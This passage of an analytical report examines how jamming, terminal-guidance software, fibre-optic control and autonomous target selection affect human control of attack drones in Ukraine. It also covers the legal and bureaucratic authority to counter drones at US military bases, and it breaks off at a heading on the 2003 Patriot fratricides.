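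Both armies have had trouble with jamming their own forces. Justin Bronk, Nick Reynolds and Jack Watling of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research institute, reported in 2022 that heavy Russian jamming disrupted Ukrainian air-defence radars at the start of the full-scale invasion. It also interfered with Russian communications, and the Russians cut it back within days, after which the Ukrainian defences recovered. The Russians had permission to jam, but they coordinated it too little with their own communications and lost their early advantage.

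Watling and Reynolds found that by spring 2023 the Russians had about one major electronic warfare system for every ten kilometres of front, and Ukraine was losing roughly 10,000 drones a month. In early 2025 they estimated that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets, but that figure doesn't separate friendly jamming from enemy jamming, technical faults and pilot error. Neither army publishes how many of its own drones it has jammed by mistake. Many vehicles and trenches now have small jammers, so a drone crew has to coordinate with many people instead of one electronic warfare officer.

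No published data separate the benefit of faster permission from that of better engineering and supply, but the time scales allow a rough judgement. Suppose the enemy makes an important change every 14 days. A force that takes 72 hours to field an answer lacks one 21% of the time, and a force that takes 24 hours lacks one 7% of the time. Waiting two hours for permission to use the new setting would add only 0.6 percentage points. If the answer took the 120 days that the fighter wing allows for routine updates, the enemy would have changed eight times before it reached every aircraft, although radars generally change less often than drone links.

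By this account, most of the advantage in adapting has come from engineering, supply and direct contact between makers and front-line units. Permission matters most in the last minute, when a drone is already approaching and a vehicle's crew has to switch on its jammer at once. Both armies have largely dealt with this problem by giving jammers to the people under attack, although this causes more interference with friendly drones.

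Some changes in drone design make permission to jam irrelevant. In 2024 Russian units began using drones that unwind a fibre-optic cable behind them and receive the pilot's commands through it, and Ukraine soon did the same. These drones have no radio link to jam, and other designs keep flying to the target after jamming has cut the link. Even a crew with permission to jam and an up-to-date jammer needs a gun, a net or another drone to stop them.

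## Drones that complete an attack after losing their operator

The attack drones that both armies in Ukraine use most are small first-person-view (FPV) drones, whose pilots watch the drone's camera feed through goggles. The pilot needs one radio link for the video and another for the controls, and often loses them just before the drone reaches its target. Hills and buildings block the signal as the drone descends, and the target may have its own jammer, which works best at close range. A drone that can't guide itself then usually crashes.

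Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, kept statistics during six months with a Ukrainian FPV team in 2024 and 2025. Jajcay (2025) reports in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* that 43% of the team's sorties hit the intended target and exploded. Enemy jamming brought down 31%. Ukrainian jammers that nobody had warned the team about accounted for about 3%, and other drones on the same frequency for at least another 3%.

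Terminal guidance is onboard software that steers a drone through the last part of its flight to a target without a radio link. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with such AI functions, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it built that year. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that large-scale use began on short-range FPV drones in 2025 and on mid-range drones in 2026. DroneXL (2026) reported that by July 2026 Ukrainian factories were fitting modules from one company, The Fourth Law, to tens of thousands of drones a month.

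Jamming was the main reason the software spread, but the software also makes up for a shortage of good pilots. The standard Ukrainian course took about five weeks, and Jajcay doubted the quality of its graduates. Soldiers can learn to use a drone with autonomous functions in between 30 minutes and a day, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington.

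### What the software does

The pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target in the video and selects it. The software then tracks the target from frame to frame and steers the drone toward it. In at least one widely used system, the pilot can make small corrections while the link works. If the link fails, the drone continues its attack.

This kind of software can follow an object without identifying it. According to Bondar's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026), Russia's Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, tracks a moving object by its contrast with the background and cannot distinguish an armoured vehicle from any other vehicle. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* described the same limit in Russian and Ukrainian drones, which could lock on to a target but not distinguish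 between targets by themselves. The pilot therefore still has to judge whether the object is a lawful target.

A drone that searches for its own targets has to recognise types of object and apply a rule about which ones to attack. People choose the area and the type of target before launch, but no one has to look at the particular truck or person before the drone strikes. This is advance delegation to a machine, whereas a drone with only terminal guidance has a human in the loop until the pilot hands over control.

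### Hit rates with and without guidance

The most quoted figures come from the CSIS study, which found that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. The figures are based on interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, and no one ran a controlled trial. The study also counted success generously, since Ukrainian forces expected a drone to strike within a "reasonable radius" and a successful strike might hit a tank without destroying it.

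How much a crew gains from guidance depends on how skilled it already is. According to the study, highly skilled pilots succeed 30–50% of the time without guidance. A rise to 75% would less than double the success rate of a pilot who already hits 40% of the time, but would increase it fivefold for one who hits 15%.

Jajcay's statistics can be used to estimate roughly how much guidance would have helped. The team's hit rate would have risen from 43% to about 62% if guidance had saved every sortie lost to enemy jamming and those sorties had then succeeded as often as the rest. This estimate is optimistic, because the software can help only if the pilot has found and selected the target before the picture disappears. To reach 70–80%, the software would also have had to correct a lot of poor flying.

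Manufacturers' figures are similar but no easier to verify. The Fourth Law and its partners claim two to four times as many hits for about 10% more cost, and Defence Matters notes that they have published no independent test data. *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost* (Velhan) cites a Le Monde report that all of the first ten test launches with the company's TFL-1 module hit. A system that hits 75% of the time would hit ten out of ten in about one series in 18, so the result is encouraging but weak evidence of the exact hit rate, especially in combat.

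The figures for 2026 measure use rather than accuracy. A defence source told Janes that Ukraine launched more than 10,000 Hornets, an American-made mid-range attack drone, in the three months to early September, and that most of their strikes used AI guidance and targeting (Rozouvan, in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). RSIS (2026), a Singaporean school of international studies, reports that analysts assessed 130 mid-range strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May. These two numbers can't be used to calculate a hit rate, because they cover different months and analysts can count only the strikes for which they have evidence.

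Guidance probably improves results substantially for an ordinary crew under heavy jamming. The midpoints of the CSIS ranges imply a fivefold gain, which seems plausible only for weak pilots. Nobody has published a comparison of guided and unguided drones flown by the same crews against the same defences.

### What the pilot can no longer do

The TFL-1 module guides a drone through its last 400 to 500 metres. At 60 kilometres an hour, that takes 24 to 30 seconds, long enough for someone to walk 35 or 40 metres. A civilian who was out of the camera's view when the pilot selected a parked truck may be standing beside it when the drone arrives. If jamming has cut the link, the pilot cannot see the civilian or call off the attack. The pilot would also miss an attempt by soldiers in the truck to surrender, or a red cross on its side that only a closer view would show.

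A mortar crew cannot recall a shell either, and it may be in the air for about as long. But the shell lands roughly where the crew aimed it, while the drone follows its target. If the target is a truck that drives from an empty road into a market, the shell hits the road, but the drone hits the truck in the market.

Guidance also keeps an attack going after the drone loses contact with its pilot, unless something physically stops it. Without guidance, a broken link usually ended the attack, although an armed drone still came down somewhere. A jammer on a vehicle therefore gave some protection to everyone nearby, including people the pilot had mistaken for soldiers. The manufacturer could make a guided drone abort whenever it lost contact, but then jamming would defeat it again.

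### Fibre-optic control

Drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable avoid this problem because the pilot can see the video feed and steer until impact. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's Australian Army study based on 38 interviews, reports that Ukrainian radio expert Serhiy Beskrestnov first documented Russian fibre-optic drones on 7 March 2024, and that Ukraine copied them within about a week. One manufacturer told Molloy that their company had built such a drone in 2022, when 500 metres of cable cost $1,000. By January 2026 the typical range was 15 to 25 kilometres, and later reports put it at 40 to 50.

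The cable also works where radio does not, such as in basements and stairwells. A pilot can land the drone beside a road and wait for a vehicle, which gives the pilot more time to look at a target before attacking it. But the spool is heavy, and the cable can snag if the drone circles or doubles back. In the woods of Russia's Kursk region, Russian pilots had to fly so slowly that Ukrainian soldiers could shoot the drones down with shotguns.

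Guidance software has also been cheaper than cable. In 2025 a drone with ten kilometres of cable cost about twice as much as a radio-controlled one of similar range, while the makers of TFL-1 said its guidance added a tenth to a drone's cost. A cable is also impractical for the Hornet, which flies more than 200 kilometres.

| Type of drone | Who selects the target | If the radio link fails near the target | Can a person call off the attack in the last seconds? |
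|---|---|---|---|
| Radio control only | Pilot | It usually crashes | Yes, while the link works |
| Radio control with terminal guidance | Pilot | It continues to the selected target | Only while the link works, and if the system allows it |
| Fibre-optic control | Pilot | It has no radio link to lose | Yes, unless the cable breaks |
| Automatic target selection | Software | It continues to search or attack | Only if it has a working link and someone is watching |

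A pilot who can call off an attack may still choose to carry it out. Russian FPV pilots have attacked civilians they could see live on their screens, so often that people call the practice a "human safari". The Institute for the Study of War reports that a United Nations inquiry found these tactics were war crimes and crimes against humanity. Fibre-optic control keeps a careful pilot able to stop an attack, but it also gives a pilot who wants to kill civilians a more reliable weapon.

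### Interceptor drones

Interceptor drones attack other drones in the air, and their pilots can run out of time even with a perfect link. Ukraine built about 100,000 of these drones in 2025. They cost $1,000 to $5,000 each, compared with hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars for an air-defence missile. A radar crew guides the pilot toward the target until the pilot can see it.

The time available depends on the direction of approach. Suppose an interceptor flies at 300 kilometres an hour. Chasing a propeller-driven drone flying at 180, it closes a gap of two kilometres in a minute. It cannot catch a jet-powered drone flying at 400 from behind, so it has to approach head-on, which closes the same gap in about ten seconds. Some FPV drones have signal delays of two to three seconds, according to the CSIS study. With a two-second delay, the interceptor in the head-on approach would be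 almost 400 metres closer to the drone than the pilot's picture shows.

Molloy reported that Ukraine intercepted 92% of Russia's Shahed-type attack drones in May 2026. Zoria (2026) reported in *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* that the rate against the faster jet-powered drones had reached only 55% by late September. Shorter reaction times would help explain the gap, but faster drones are also harder for guns and missiles to hit.

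Some pilots now work far from the launch site. Ukraine's first confirmed interception by a remotely operated drone was on 24 March 2026, and the next month the defence minister said that pilots could shoot down targets hundreds or even thousands of kilometres away. This keeps pilots safe but makes them depend on long-distance communications. In October, Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) reported that disruptions to Starlink's satellite internet threatened Ukraine's progress against jet-powered drones.

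Letting software control the last seconds of an interception is less risky than doing so in an attack on the ground, because the target has no one aboard and the radar crew can often establish that it is hostile before the final approach. The worst errors would be hitting a crewed aircraft or dropping wreckage on people below, and the crew can guard against both by deciding where and when interceptors may fly. One Ukrainian practitioner told Molloy that all the manufacturers were working on fully autonomous interceptors, "but they are not there yet".

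### From request to strike

Even in optimal conditions, Jajcay's team needed about 15 minutes from the first request to impact. A well-trained mortar crew could do the same job in less than five. Neither figure includes the time taken to notice the target and decide to request an attack. No Ukrainian unit has published times for the whole process from detection to strike.

Flying accounts for much of the 15 minutes. A pilot could be up to ten kilometres from the target, which is a ten-minute flight at 60 kilometres an hour. That would leave five minutes for everything else, including preparing the drone. A quarter of the drones had a fault that kept them on the ground.

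The long waits came from the need to avoid interference between friendly units. As many as a dozen teams shared a handful of frequencies, and a team sometimes waited half an hour for a free one. When Ukrainian units switched on their own jammers, they could ground the drones for several hours.

Jajcay mentions no separate wait for approval. Requests came from higher command, so they also served as permission, and commanders sometimes insisted on flights the team expected to fail. The approval delay after a request was therefore probably close to zero, though commanders may have taken time to decide before sending it. This is one team's experience, and a unit under stricter commanders might have waited longer.

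In its mid-range campaign against Russian supply lines, Ukraine delegates authority in advance. An officer of the First Azov Corps described the procedure in TWZ's *Inside Ukraine's AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* (June 2026). Intelligence staff decide which types of vehicle and cargo take priority, and each unit receives its own section of road. The units send drones to hunt there, and the operator makes the final decision to strike.

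Strikes deep inside Russia take far more preparation. An operator of the long-range Lyutyi drone told CSIS that he usually received a plan of 15 to 20 pages that described the mission minute by minute. Any approval delay would occur during that planning, but it seldom causes a missed opportunity to strike, because targets such as oil refineries don't move.

Ukrainian FPV pilots already have permission to attack, unlike Cyber Command in 2016, which had access to its targets but had to wait for approval. The pilots can no longer steer their drones when the enemy cuts the link, and faster approval would not restore the video feed. Terminal guidance spread mainly as a way to deal with broken communications, and it reduces human control even in an army where nobody waits for approval.

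### When the drone can choose its own target

One objection is that the reason for an operator's silence makes little difference once manufacturers add automatic target selection. A drone that can find a target after jamming cuts its link can also find one while the operator waits for a superior's permission.

The Hornet gives this objection some force. The Azov officer said that the drone can recognise and attack a target without the operator. The officer said that the corps' policy is to leave the decision exclusively to a person, but added that this was "usually" what happened and that the whole process could run without people if necessary. Shumlianskyi (2026), in *American Hornet*, writes, largely on the basis of Russian analyses, that the operator chooses from possible targets that the software labels on a screen. But George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War says that the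 Hornet's guidance lets it select a target independently once it is over Russian territory, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*.

These accounts are compatible if Barros is describing what the drone can do and the officer is describing what the corps allows. In that case, a rule made by the unit keeps the human in the loop, and a commander could change it quickly. Shumlianskyi also mentions cases in which a Hornet changed its target and attacked infantry, but it is unclear whether an operator or the software made the change.

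Russia seems to have gone further with the V2U, an attack drone with a range of 40 to 60 kilometres. Examples that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 contained a modem for mobile networks, but those from October and November had no means of communication. The later version therefore has no link that can be jammed, and no operator can recall it or approve its choice of target. Bondar concludes that Russia has likely used a fully autonomous weapon in combat.

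In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked. Bondar treats this as a case of drones selecting their own target. But drones recovered that summer contained modems, so an operator might still have been able to intervene in May.

Outsiders can rarely settle such questions, because wreckage may show what a drone could do but seldom who chose its target. Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of a strike by a Lancet, another Russian drone, thought its movements were more consistent with a human pilot than with the autonomy that had been reported. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers*, the Ukrainian drone manufacturer Alexander Kokhanovskyy said in 2026 that Ukraine had sent ten fully autonomous quadcopters to the front two years earlier.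 Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) placed the test near the town of Chasiv Yar but still treated it as unconfirmed in August.

In most attack drones whose workings are public, a person still selects the target. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) reported in June 2026 that people still flew Ukraine's drones by hand until the software took over the last part of the approach. All the mass-produced versions of the Molniya have basic AI functions, but an operator selects the target. For these drones, approval delay and loss of control remain separate problems, since faster approval from a commander would not change when or why the pilot loses control.

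It is weaker for the Hornet, because jamming is only part of the reason for its automation. The Azov officer estimated that electronic warfare makes up about 10% of Russia's efforts against drones, behind methods such as nets, interceptors and soldiers with shotguns. The officer said one advantage of automatic recognition and attack is the ability to launch several drones at once. Some Ukrainian units already use small groups of drones in which a person marks the area to attack and the drones coordinate which one strikes and when, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Decoder.

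Approval delay can return when one operator supervises several drones, even if every link works. Suppose an operator is supervising five Hornets that all find trucks at the same moment, and needs 20 seconds to judge each target. The fifth drone waits 80 seconds before the operator looks at its picture, and by then a truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour has moved 1.3 kilometres. The unit could add operators, launch fewer drones at once, or let the drones choose. The last option needs no new equipment, but the unit would give up control for speed.

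## Counter-drone authority at US bases

Both armies in Ukraine give jammers to soldiers under attack, who switch them on without asking for approval, but commanders of bases in the United States work under peacetime law, with airliners overhead and towns nearby. CBS News' *How the U.S. is confronting the threat posed by drones* reports that unidentified drones flew over Langley Air Force Base in Virginia on 17 nights in December 2023. The incursions eventually forced the Air Force to move F-22 fighters to other bases, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Many US Bases Still Lack Sufficient Tech to Track Drone Incursions*.

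### The drones over Langley

The local broadcaster WHRO (2024) reported that the base commander had authority to shoot down drones that posed a threat. But the Pentagon said these drones did not appear to show hostile intent, and ten months later it still did not know whether they belonged to a company, a hobbyist or a spy. An official in the Biden White House later told CBS News that the operators were probably hobbyists. Glen VanHerck, a retired general who had headed U.S. Northern Command, which defends North America, rejected this based on the evidence he had seen.

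At a hearing in May 2025, Representative Rob Wittman of Virginia said that the commander's superiors told the commander he already had the authority if he saw an imminent threat (Office of Rep. Wittman, *Q and A from TAL Hearing 5.1.25*, 2025). By Wittman's account, the commander replied, "I'm asking if I use that authority, will you back me?", and none of them would promise to. Wittman heard this second-hand or later, and he said the incursions lasted over 45 days, far longer than other accounts do.

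If Wittman's account is right, the commander already had formal permission, but he alone would have been held responsible if a drone had fallen on a house in the neighbouring city of Hampton or turned out to belong to a teenager. Approval delay can therefore persist after a force has delegated authority, because commanders who doubt that their superiors will support their decisions keep asking for approval.

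Even with support from senior officials, Langley might not have been able to stop the drones. In April 2025 Pentagon officials told a House committee that the military still could not comprehensively identify, track and engage drones like those at Langley. The problem had spread by then, with the Pentagon counting about 350 drone flights over nearly 100 US installations in 2024, according to WTOP's *Unidentified drones remain problem for US military bases* (2025).

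### What section 130i permits

American law treats a drone as an aircraft, so someone who destroys one or intercepts its radio link may be committing a federal crime. Congress made an exception for the military in 2016. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces § 130i* lets the secretary of defense, and the personnel whom the secretary authorises, take six kinds of action against a drone that threatens a covered site:

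- detect and track it, if necessary by intercepting its control signals
- warn its operator
- disrupt its control link
- take control of it
- confiscate it
- use reasonable force to disable or destroy it

A site is covered only if it meets three conditions. It must be in the United States or a US territory. The secretary of defense must have identified it through a risk assessment, consulting the secretary of transportation about the airspace. And it must relate directly to one of nine missions: nuclear deterrence, missile defence, national security space, protection of the president and vice president, air defence of the United States, combat support agencies, special operations, high-explosive munitions, and major test ranges.

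General Gregory Guillot, who leads Northern Command, told senators that only about half of 360 US bases had permission to defend themselves against drones, according to The War Zone's *Drones Over U.S. Bases May Be Threatening Spy Flights*. With or without that permission, every base has the right to defend itself against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. That right is little use against a drone that only hovers and films, which is what most commanders have had to deal with.

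Under the law as amended up to December 2024, the authority for five of the nine missions, including air defence and special operations, expires on 31 December 2026 unless the president extends it by 180 days. Congress had already moved that date twice.

### The approvals a base needs first

Covered status alone does not allow a base to operate a counter-drone system. Under a Pentagon policy of May 2020, officials had to buy a system, install it and test it in an operational setting. They also had to coordinate with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which manages civil air traffic, and the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates civilian use of radio. Only then could they submit a "section 130i package", forms proving that they had completed the tests, the coordination, and the safety and legal assessments.

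The base therefore had to pay for a system before knowing whether it could use it, which gave a commander with a small budget good reason not to start.

The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026), an advisory dated 20 January, draws on visits to ten installations and activities that had experienced drone incursions, and on interviews with 31 defence organisations and four other government bodies. The inspectors found more than 20 Pentagon documents on the domestic use of counter-drone systems. Most were secret, and some of their requirements contradicted one another.

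One of the advisory's two concerns is that nobody had clearly explained which sites qualify. The Pentagon drew up a list of covered sites in 2018, but by May 2025 its policy office and the military services were keeping separate lists that did not match.

Luke Air Force Base in Arizona was not covered, although 75% of the world's F-35 pilots train there, so its personnel could not use counter-drone systems to keep drones away from the training. Army Times' *Bureaucratic confusion leaves DOD sites exposed to drones, DOD IG says* quotes the inspectors: "DOD officials told us that training is not covered." Plant 42, an aircraft factory in California, had several drone incidents in 2024. The Air Force's own list showed it as covered, but Air Force officials told the inspectors that it was not, and Pentagon officials could not say either way. Covered status would not have helped the Navy's shipbuilding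 office in Newport News, because its guards were contractors and the law authorised only troops and government employees.

The other concern is the approval package, because each service had its own forms and chain of signatures, and officials within one service disagreed about which systems section 130i allowed. Some might never have applied, because they believed it did not allow their systems. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General concluded that "a large percentage of installations" had no operational approval. The surrounding detail is redacted, so the public does not know the percentage or how long a package usually took.

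### Sixty-seven seconds

A base with a covered site and an approved system still has to decide what to do about a particular drone. The Army's counter-drone office and RAND, a research organisation, began running wargames on drone defence in 2022, at first mainly about technology. The sixth, in March 2025, focused on who had the responsibility and authority to defend a base. Military Times' *These wargames explored drone attacks on US military bases* (2025) reports that more than 100 people from over 30 federal and state agencies took part. They worked through attacks on Fort Bliss in Texas and Joint Base Pearl Harbor in Hawaii, with drones approaching from different heights, directions and distances.

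Christopher Pernin of RAND gave the example of a drone flying down the Potomac toward the Pentagon. The FAA may have approved the flight, but the people at the Pentagon have to check, and "you've got 67 seconds to figure this out." Identifying the drone would take most of that time, and a standing permission to fire does not make identification faster.

Pernin also found that the rules differed widely among the roughly 500 US installations. At some, commanders had told their troops to do whatever was needed. At others, Pernin suspected, a soldier who saw a drone across the base would not know whether to stop it. Some commanders had authority under section 130i to stop drones, while others could be prosecuted for doing so. During the game, participants would assign a task to another agency, and its representative in the room would say that the task was not their agency's job.

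The organisers said Northern Command could help when drones overwhelm a base's own defences, appear at several bases at once, or undermine public trust in the military. The command has mobile counter-drone kits that it can send by commercial aircraft. The organisers also suggested using National Guard support teams, which can deploy within 90 minutes, about 80 times as long as Pernin's 67 seconds. Such help would have suited Langley, where the drones kept coming back, but it would arrive too late to stop a single surprise attack.

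National Guard members usually serve under state command, but section 130i covers them only when they are under federal command, as Rohlfing (2026) points out in *Closing the Title 32 Gap in Domestic Counter-UAS Authority*. Guard members protecting military transport aircraft may therefore have no statutory power even to track a drone above them. Commanders can try to switch them to federal status, but probably not quickly enough to respond to a drone already overhead. Rohlfing, a Navy officer, proposes letting governors authorise Guard members to act within limits set by the secretary of defense.

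The word "approval" covers two decisions that differ in almost every respect, and a reform of one may do nothing for the other.

| | Approval to field a system | Approval to engage a drone |
|---|---|---|
| Question | May this base install and use this equipment? | May the crew act against this drone now? |
| Who answers | Service headquarters and specialist reviewers, with the FAA and radio authorities | The base commander, or someone the commander has authorised |
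| Time | Months | About a minute, or several nights if the drones keep returning |
| Main reform | Memorandum of September 2026 | Guidance of December 2025 |

### Wider powers for commanders

In June 2025 Ukrainian agents launched more than 100 small drones from trucks deep inside Russia and destroyed 20 to 40 warplanes on five airbases. American officials had already been worried about this kind of attack. That August, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, replaced the Army's counter-drone office with Joint Interagency Task Force 401, an Army-led organisation that coordinates counter-drone work across the military and with other departments.

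Hegseth signed new guidance on section 130i on 8 December 2025, six weeks before the Inspector General's advisory. The Pentagon announced the guidance in late January, after the advisory had become public. A spokesman for the task force did not dispute the inspectors' findings but told DefenseScoop that some of their information was 18 months old (*Pentagon broadens counter-drone authorities in bid to shore up vulnerable U.S. bases*).

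*JIATF-401 Announces Updated Guidance to Counter Drone Threats in the Homeland*, from the Department of War (the administration's new name for the Defense Department), describes several changes made by the guidance. Commanders may act beyond the base's fence. Unauthorised surveillance of a covered site now counts as a threat, and commanders may judge a threat from the "totality of circumstances". Trained contractors may operate the equipment, which removes the obstacle at Newport News. The service secretaries may designate covered sites and pass that power to their service chiefs. Bases may share tracking data with the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security. Each commander had 60 days to issue local procedures.

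These rules would have helped the commander at Langley, who could have treated a drone filming the base as a threat without having to establish hostile intent. The benefit to Luke is less clear. Delegation changes who decides whether a site belongs to one of the missions listed in the law, but it does not add training to those missions, and the announcement did not mention Luke.

According to the Department of War's fact sheet on the guidance, *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, the department deliberately avoided detailed criteria for engaging a drone because it wanted to trust commanders and give them flexibility. This only partly resolves the question from Langley. Without a precise rule to point to, a commander who relied on the totality of circumstances has to defend a personal judgement if something goes wrong, and may again want to know beforehand who will support it. However, a drone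 operator who learned detailed criteria could stay just outside them.

The same fact sheet says that the guidance replaced about ten outdated memoranda. The inspectors had counted more than 20 documents, including manuals and checklists, so the new guidance probably left some of them in place. In a December 2024 law, Congress gave the Pentagon 120 days to issue guidance that would speed up commanders' decisions. The guidance came in December 2025, more than seven months after the deadline.

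### The memorandum on delay

Hegseth addressed fielding in a memorandum dated 28 September 2026, which the Pentagon released on 2 October. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* that the memorandum requires reviewers to treat any delay in handling a counter-drone request as an operational risk. Reviewers normally record what might go wrong if a system goes into use. They now also have to consider what a drone might do to the base while the request is pending.

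*Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026), a summary of the department's announcement, gives the main rules. Reviewers must use earlier approvals and test data where the cases are comparable. They should grant interim or conditional approval when tests show that the risk is low or manageable. If they refuse a request, they must send written reasons to the task force. If they have not acted within 30 days, the requester notifies the secretary's office.

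If an approval authority does not respond within 30 days, the request is still not approved and the base cannot use the system. The 30-day period also applies to each authority separately. If three reviewers in succession each answer on the 29th day and a legal review then takes ten days, the base will have waited 97 days without ever having grounds to notify the secretary's office.

The memorandum names four barriers.

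| Barrier | What reviewers check | What the memorandum orders |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to operate | Whether the system's software is secure enough for military networks | One process for the whole department within 30 days, cutting approval of tested systems from months to days or weeks |
| Spectrum certification and frequencies | Whether the system's transmissions will interfere with other users | A review of how units request frequencies, and AI software to coordinate them |
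| Weapons safety | Whether the weapon endangers its crew or people nearby | No repeat review for the same system, configuration and use, unless a material change creates a new risk |
| Legal review | Whether the weapon complies with the law | A decision generally within ten days of receiving the necessary information, with results shared between services |

The weapons safety rule should save a good deal of work, since a laser is no more dangerous to its crew when a different service buys it. But the risk may depend much more on where the laser is used. A laser that is safe on a desert range can be a hazard five kilometres from a runway, so how much work the rule saves will depend largely on whether reviewers regard a new site as a material change.

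The rule on denials also favours approval, because a reviewer who refuses has to justify the decision to an organisation whose job is to speed up fielding. A cautious reviewer can instead approve with conditions, such as allowing a jammer only at low power, but a busy one may find it easiest to approve without conditions. As in the first section's calculation, a review that catches few errors may not be worth even a short wait.

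On 5 November Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it removed the role the first version had given to a deputy general counsel for unmanned systems programmes, deleted a line about a fielding review, and routed completed legal reviews through the task force's own legal adviser. Officials still have to record a delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. The Pentagon did not explain the correction.

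Neither version changes section 130i's rules for using a system against a drone. A base that gets its jammer in three weeks instead of six months has the same authority to use it.

### Lasers and airliners in Texas

Hegseth wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones. Some of the restrictions protect other people, though. Jamming can disrupt the radar, communications and satellite navigation of passing airliners, and a drone disabled over a city could fall on people below. Some bases are close to large cities and airports, which DefenseScoop cites as one reason bases are harder to defend at home. The FBI is also planning for drones that carry explosives or chemical or biological agents, and shooting at such a drone could spread the agents.

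Crews are likely to make mistakes because most intruding drones are harmless. Military Times attributes the majority of the 350 flights in 2024 to careless or curious enthusiasts. If ten of the 350 had been hostile, crews who fired at every drone would have been wrong 97% of the time. Tracking a harmless drone or warning its operator does little harm, so commanders can safely allow those actions in advance. Before using jamming or lasers, crews need to know more about who else is nearby.

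In February 2026 the FAA stopped air traffic around El Paso International Airport for more than seven hours because of a counter-drone laser operation near Fort Bliss, one of the two bases in the 2025 wargame. *Army Says Border Laser Cut Drone Activity 75%* (Ryan, 2026) attributes the closure to concerns about using the laser near civilian aircraft. In June a congressman from New Mexico was still asking the Pentagon and the FAA for more information about it, according to *US Rep. Gabe Vasquez seeks report* (Lopez, 2026).

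About two weeks after the closure, the military used a laser to shoot down a "seemingly threatening" drone near the Mexican border. Funk and Toropin (2026) reported in *US military uses laser to take down CBP drone, lawmakers say* that the drone belonged to Customs and Border Protection, the federal border agency. The FAA then closed more airspace around Fort Hancock, about 50 miles southeast of El Paso.

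This was a failure of identification and deconfliction, and quicker permission would only have made it happen sooner. A call to the border agency could have prevented it. By then, Pentagon guidance had allowed drone tracks to be shared with Homeland Security, the border agency's parent department, for 11 weeks. Either the agencies were not yet sharing the right data, or it did not reach the laser's crew in time.

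The closures also show that if the military fields a weapon before the FAA is satisfied, the FAA can close the surrounding airspace, even though it cannot order a soldier to switch off a laser. A Homeland Security official warned in August that a single drone on an active runway could cause millions of dollars in economic disruption, but the El Paso airport closed because of the defence against drones.

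In March the Pentagon and the FAA agreed to test the lasers in New Mexico (Ding, 2026, *Pentagon and FAA agree to conduct anti-drone laser tests in New Mexico*). After demonstrations at White Sands Missile Range, the FAA concluded that the systems did not increase the risk to the flying public and agreed with the military on how to coordinate future operations. If this review had come before the first deployment, the FAA would probably have had less reason to close the airspace.

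In November five departments signed a wider agreement on testing and using counter-drone systems in the United States. *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the FAA will "quickly review" proposed systems, supply data on any unsafe conditions and recommend ways to reduce the risk. The FAA may still restrict airspace if it wants more protection. The departments did not publish the text, and the quoted wording sets no deadline for the FAA's review. Hegseth's 30-day rule binds only the Pentagon's reviewers, so this agreement matters a great deal for bases near airports.

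### Results so far

In September 2026 the military said that suspected drone activity along the border in the Rio Grande Valley had fallen by about 75% since troops began using a laser there on 25 August. The laser had destroyed 11 drones in ten days. Officials acknowledged that drone operators might have changed their routes, and less than two weeks is too short a period to show a lasting decline.

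The result is also weak evidence about the new rules. The laser was working a month before Hegseth signed the memorandum on delay, and hunting smugglers' drones at the border every day is a different task from defending a base that sees an intruder a few times a year. The result is stronger evidence that the weapon works and that the military can use it near civilian traffic once the FAA has agreed to the conditions.

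At the task force's summit in August, its director, Brigadier General Matt Ross, said that the event was not "a victory lap" and that "we've got a ton of work to do" (Vincent, 2026, *One year in, America's counter-drone task force*). The memorandum is very new. The single process for authority to operate was due only at the end of October, and even a request filed on the day the memorandum was released could not have waited 30 days for an answer before November.

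By early December 2026 the Pentagon had not published how many bases had operational approval, or how long approvals took before and after the memorandum. Guillot's estimate that half of 360 bases had permission is a rough baseline for coverage, but there is none for approval times. The task force should soon be able to supply some of the missing data, since reviewers now have to send it every denial. To judge whether faster approvals have made bases safer, it would also have to count the drones that crews stopped, those they missed, and those that turned out to be friendly.

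## Patriot in 2003 and the Iran strikes of 2026 as cases of fast action with weak checks

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US crews operating Patriot, a ground-based system for intercepting missiles and aircraft, mistakenly shot down friendly aircraft and killed two British airmen and an American. The laser crew that shot down a border agency's drone in February 2026 made the same kind of mistake, but killed no one. A different kind of error occurred on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, when missiles hit a girls' school in the town of Minab. As far as is publicly known, approval delay played no part in either the Patriot or the Minab case. People approved the attacks in time, but with little independent evidence about the targets.

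### What the Patriot crew saw

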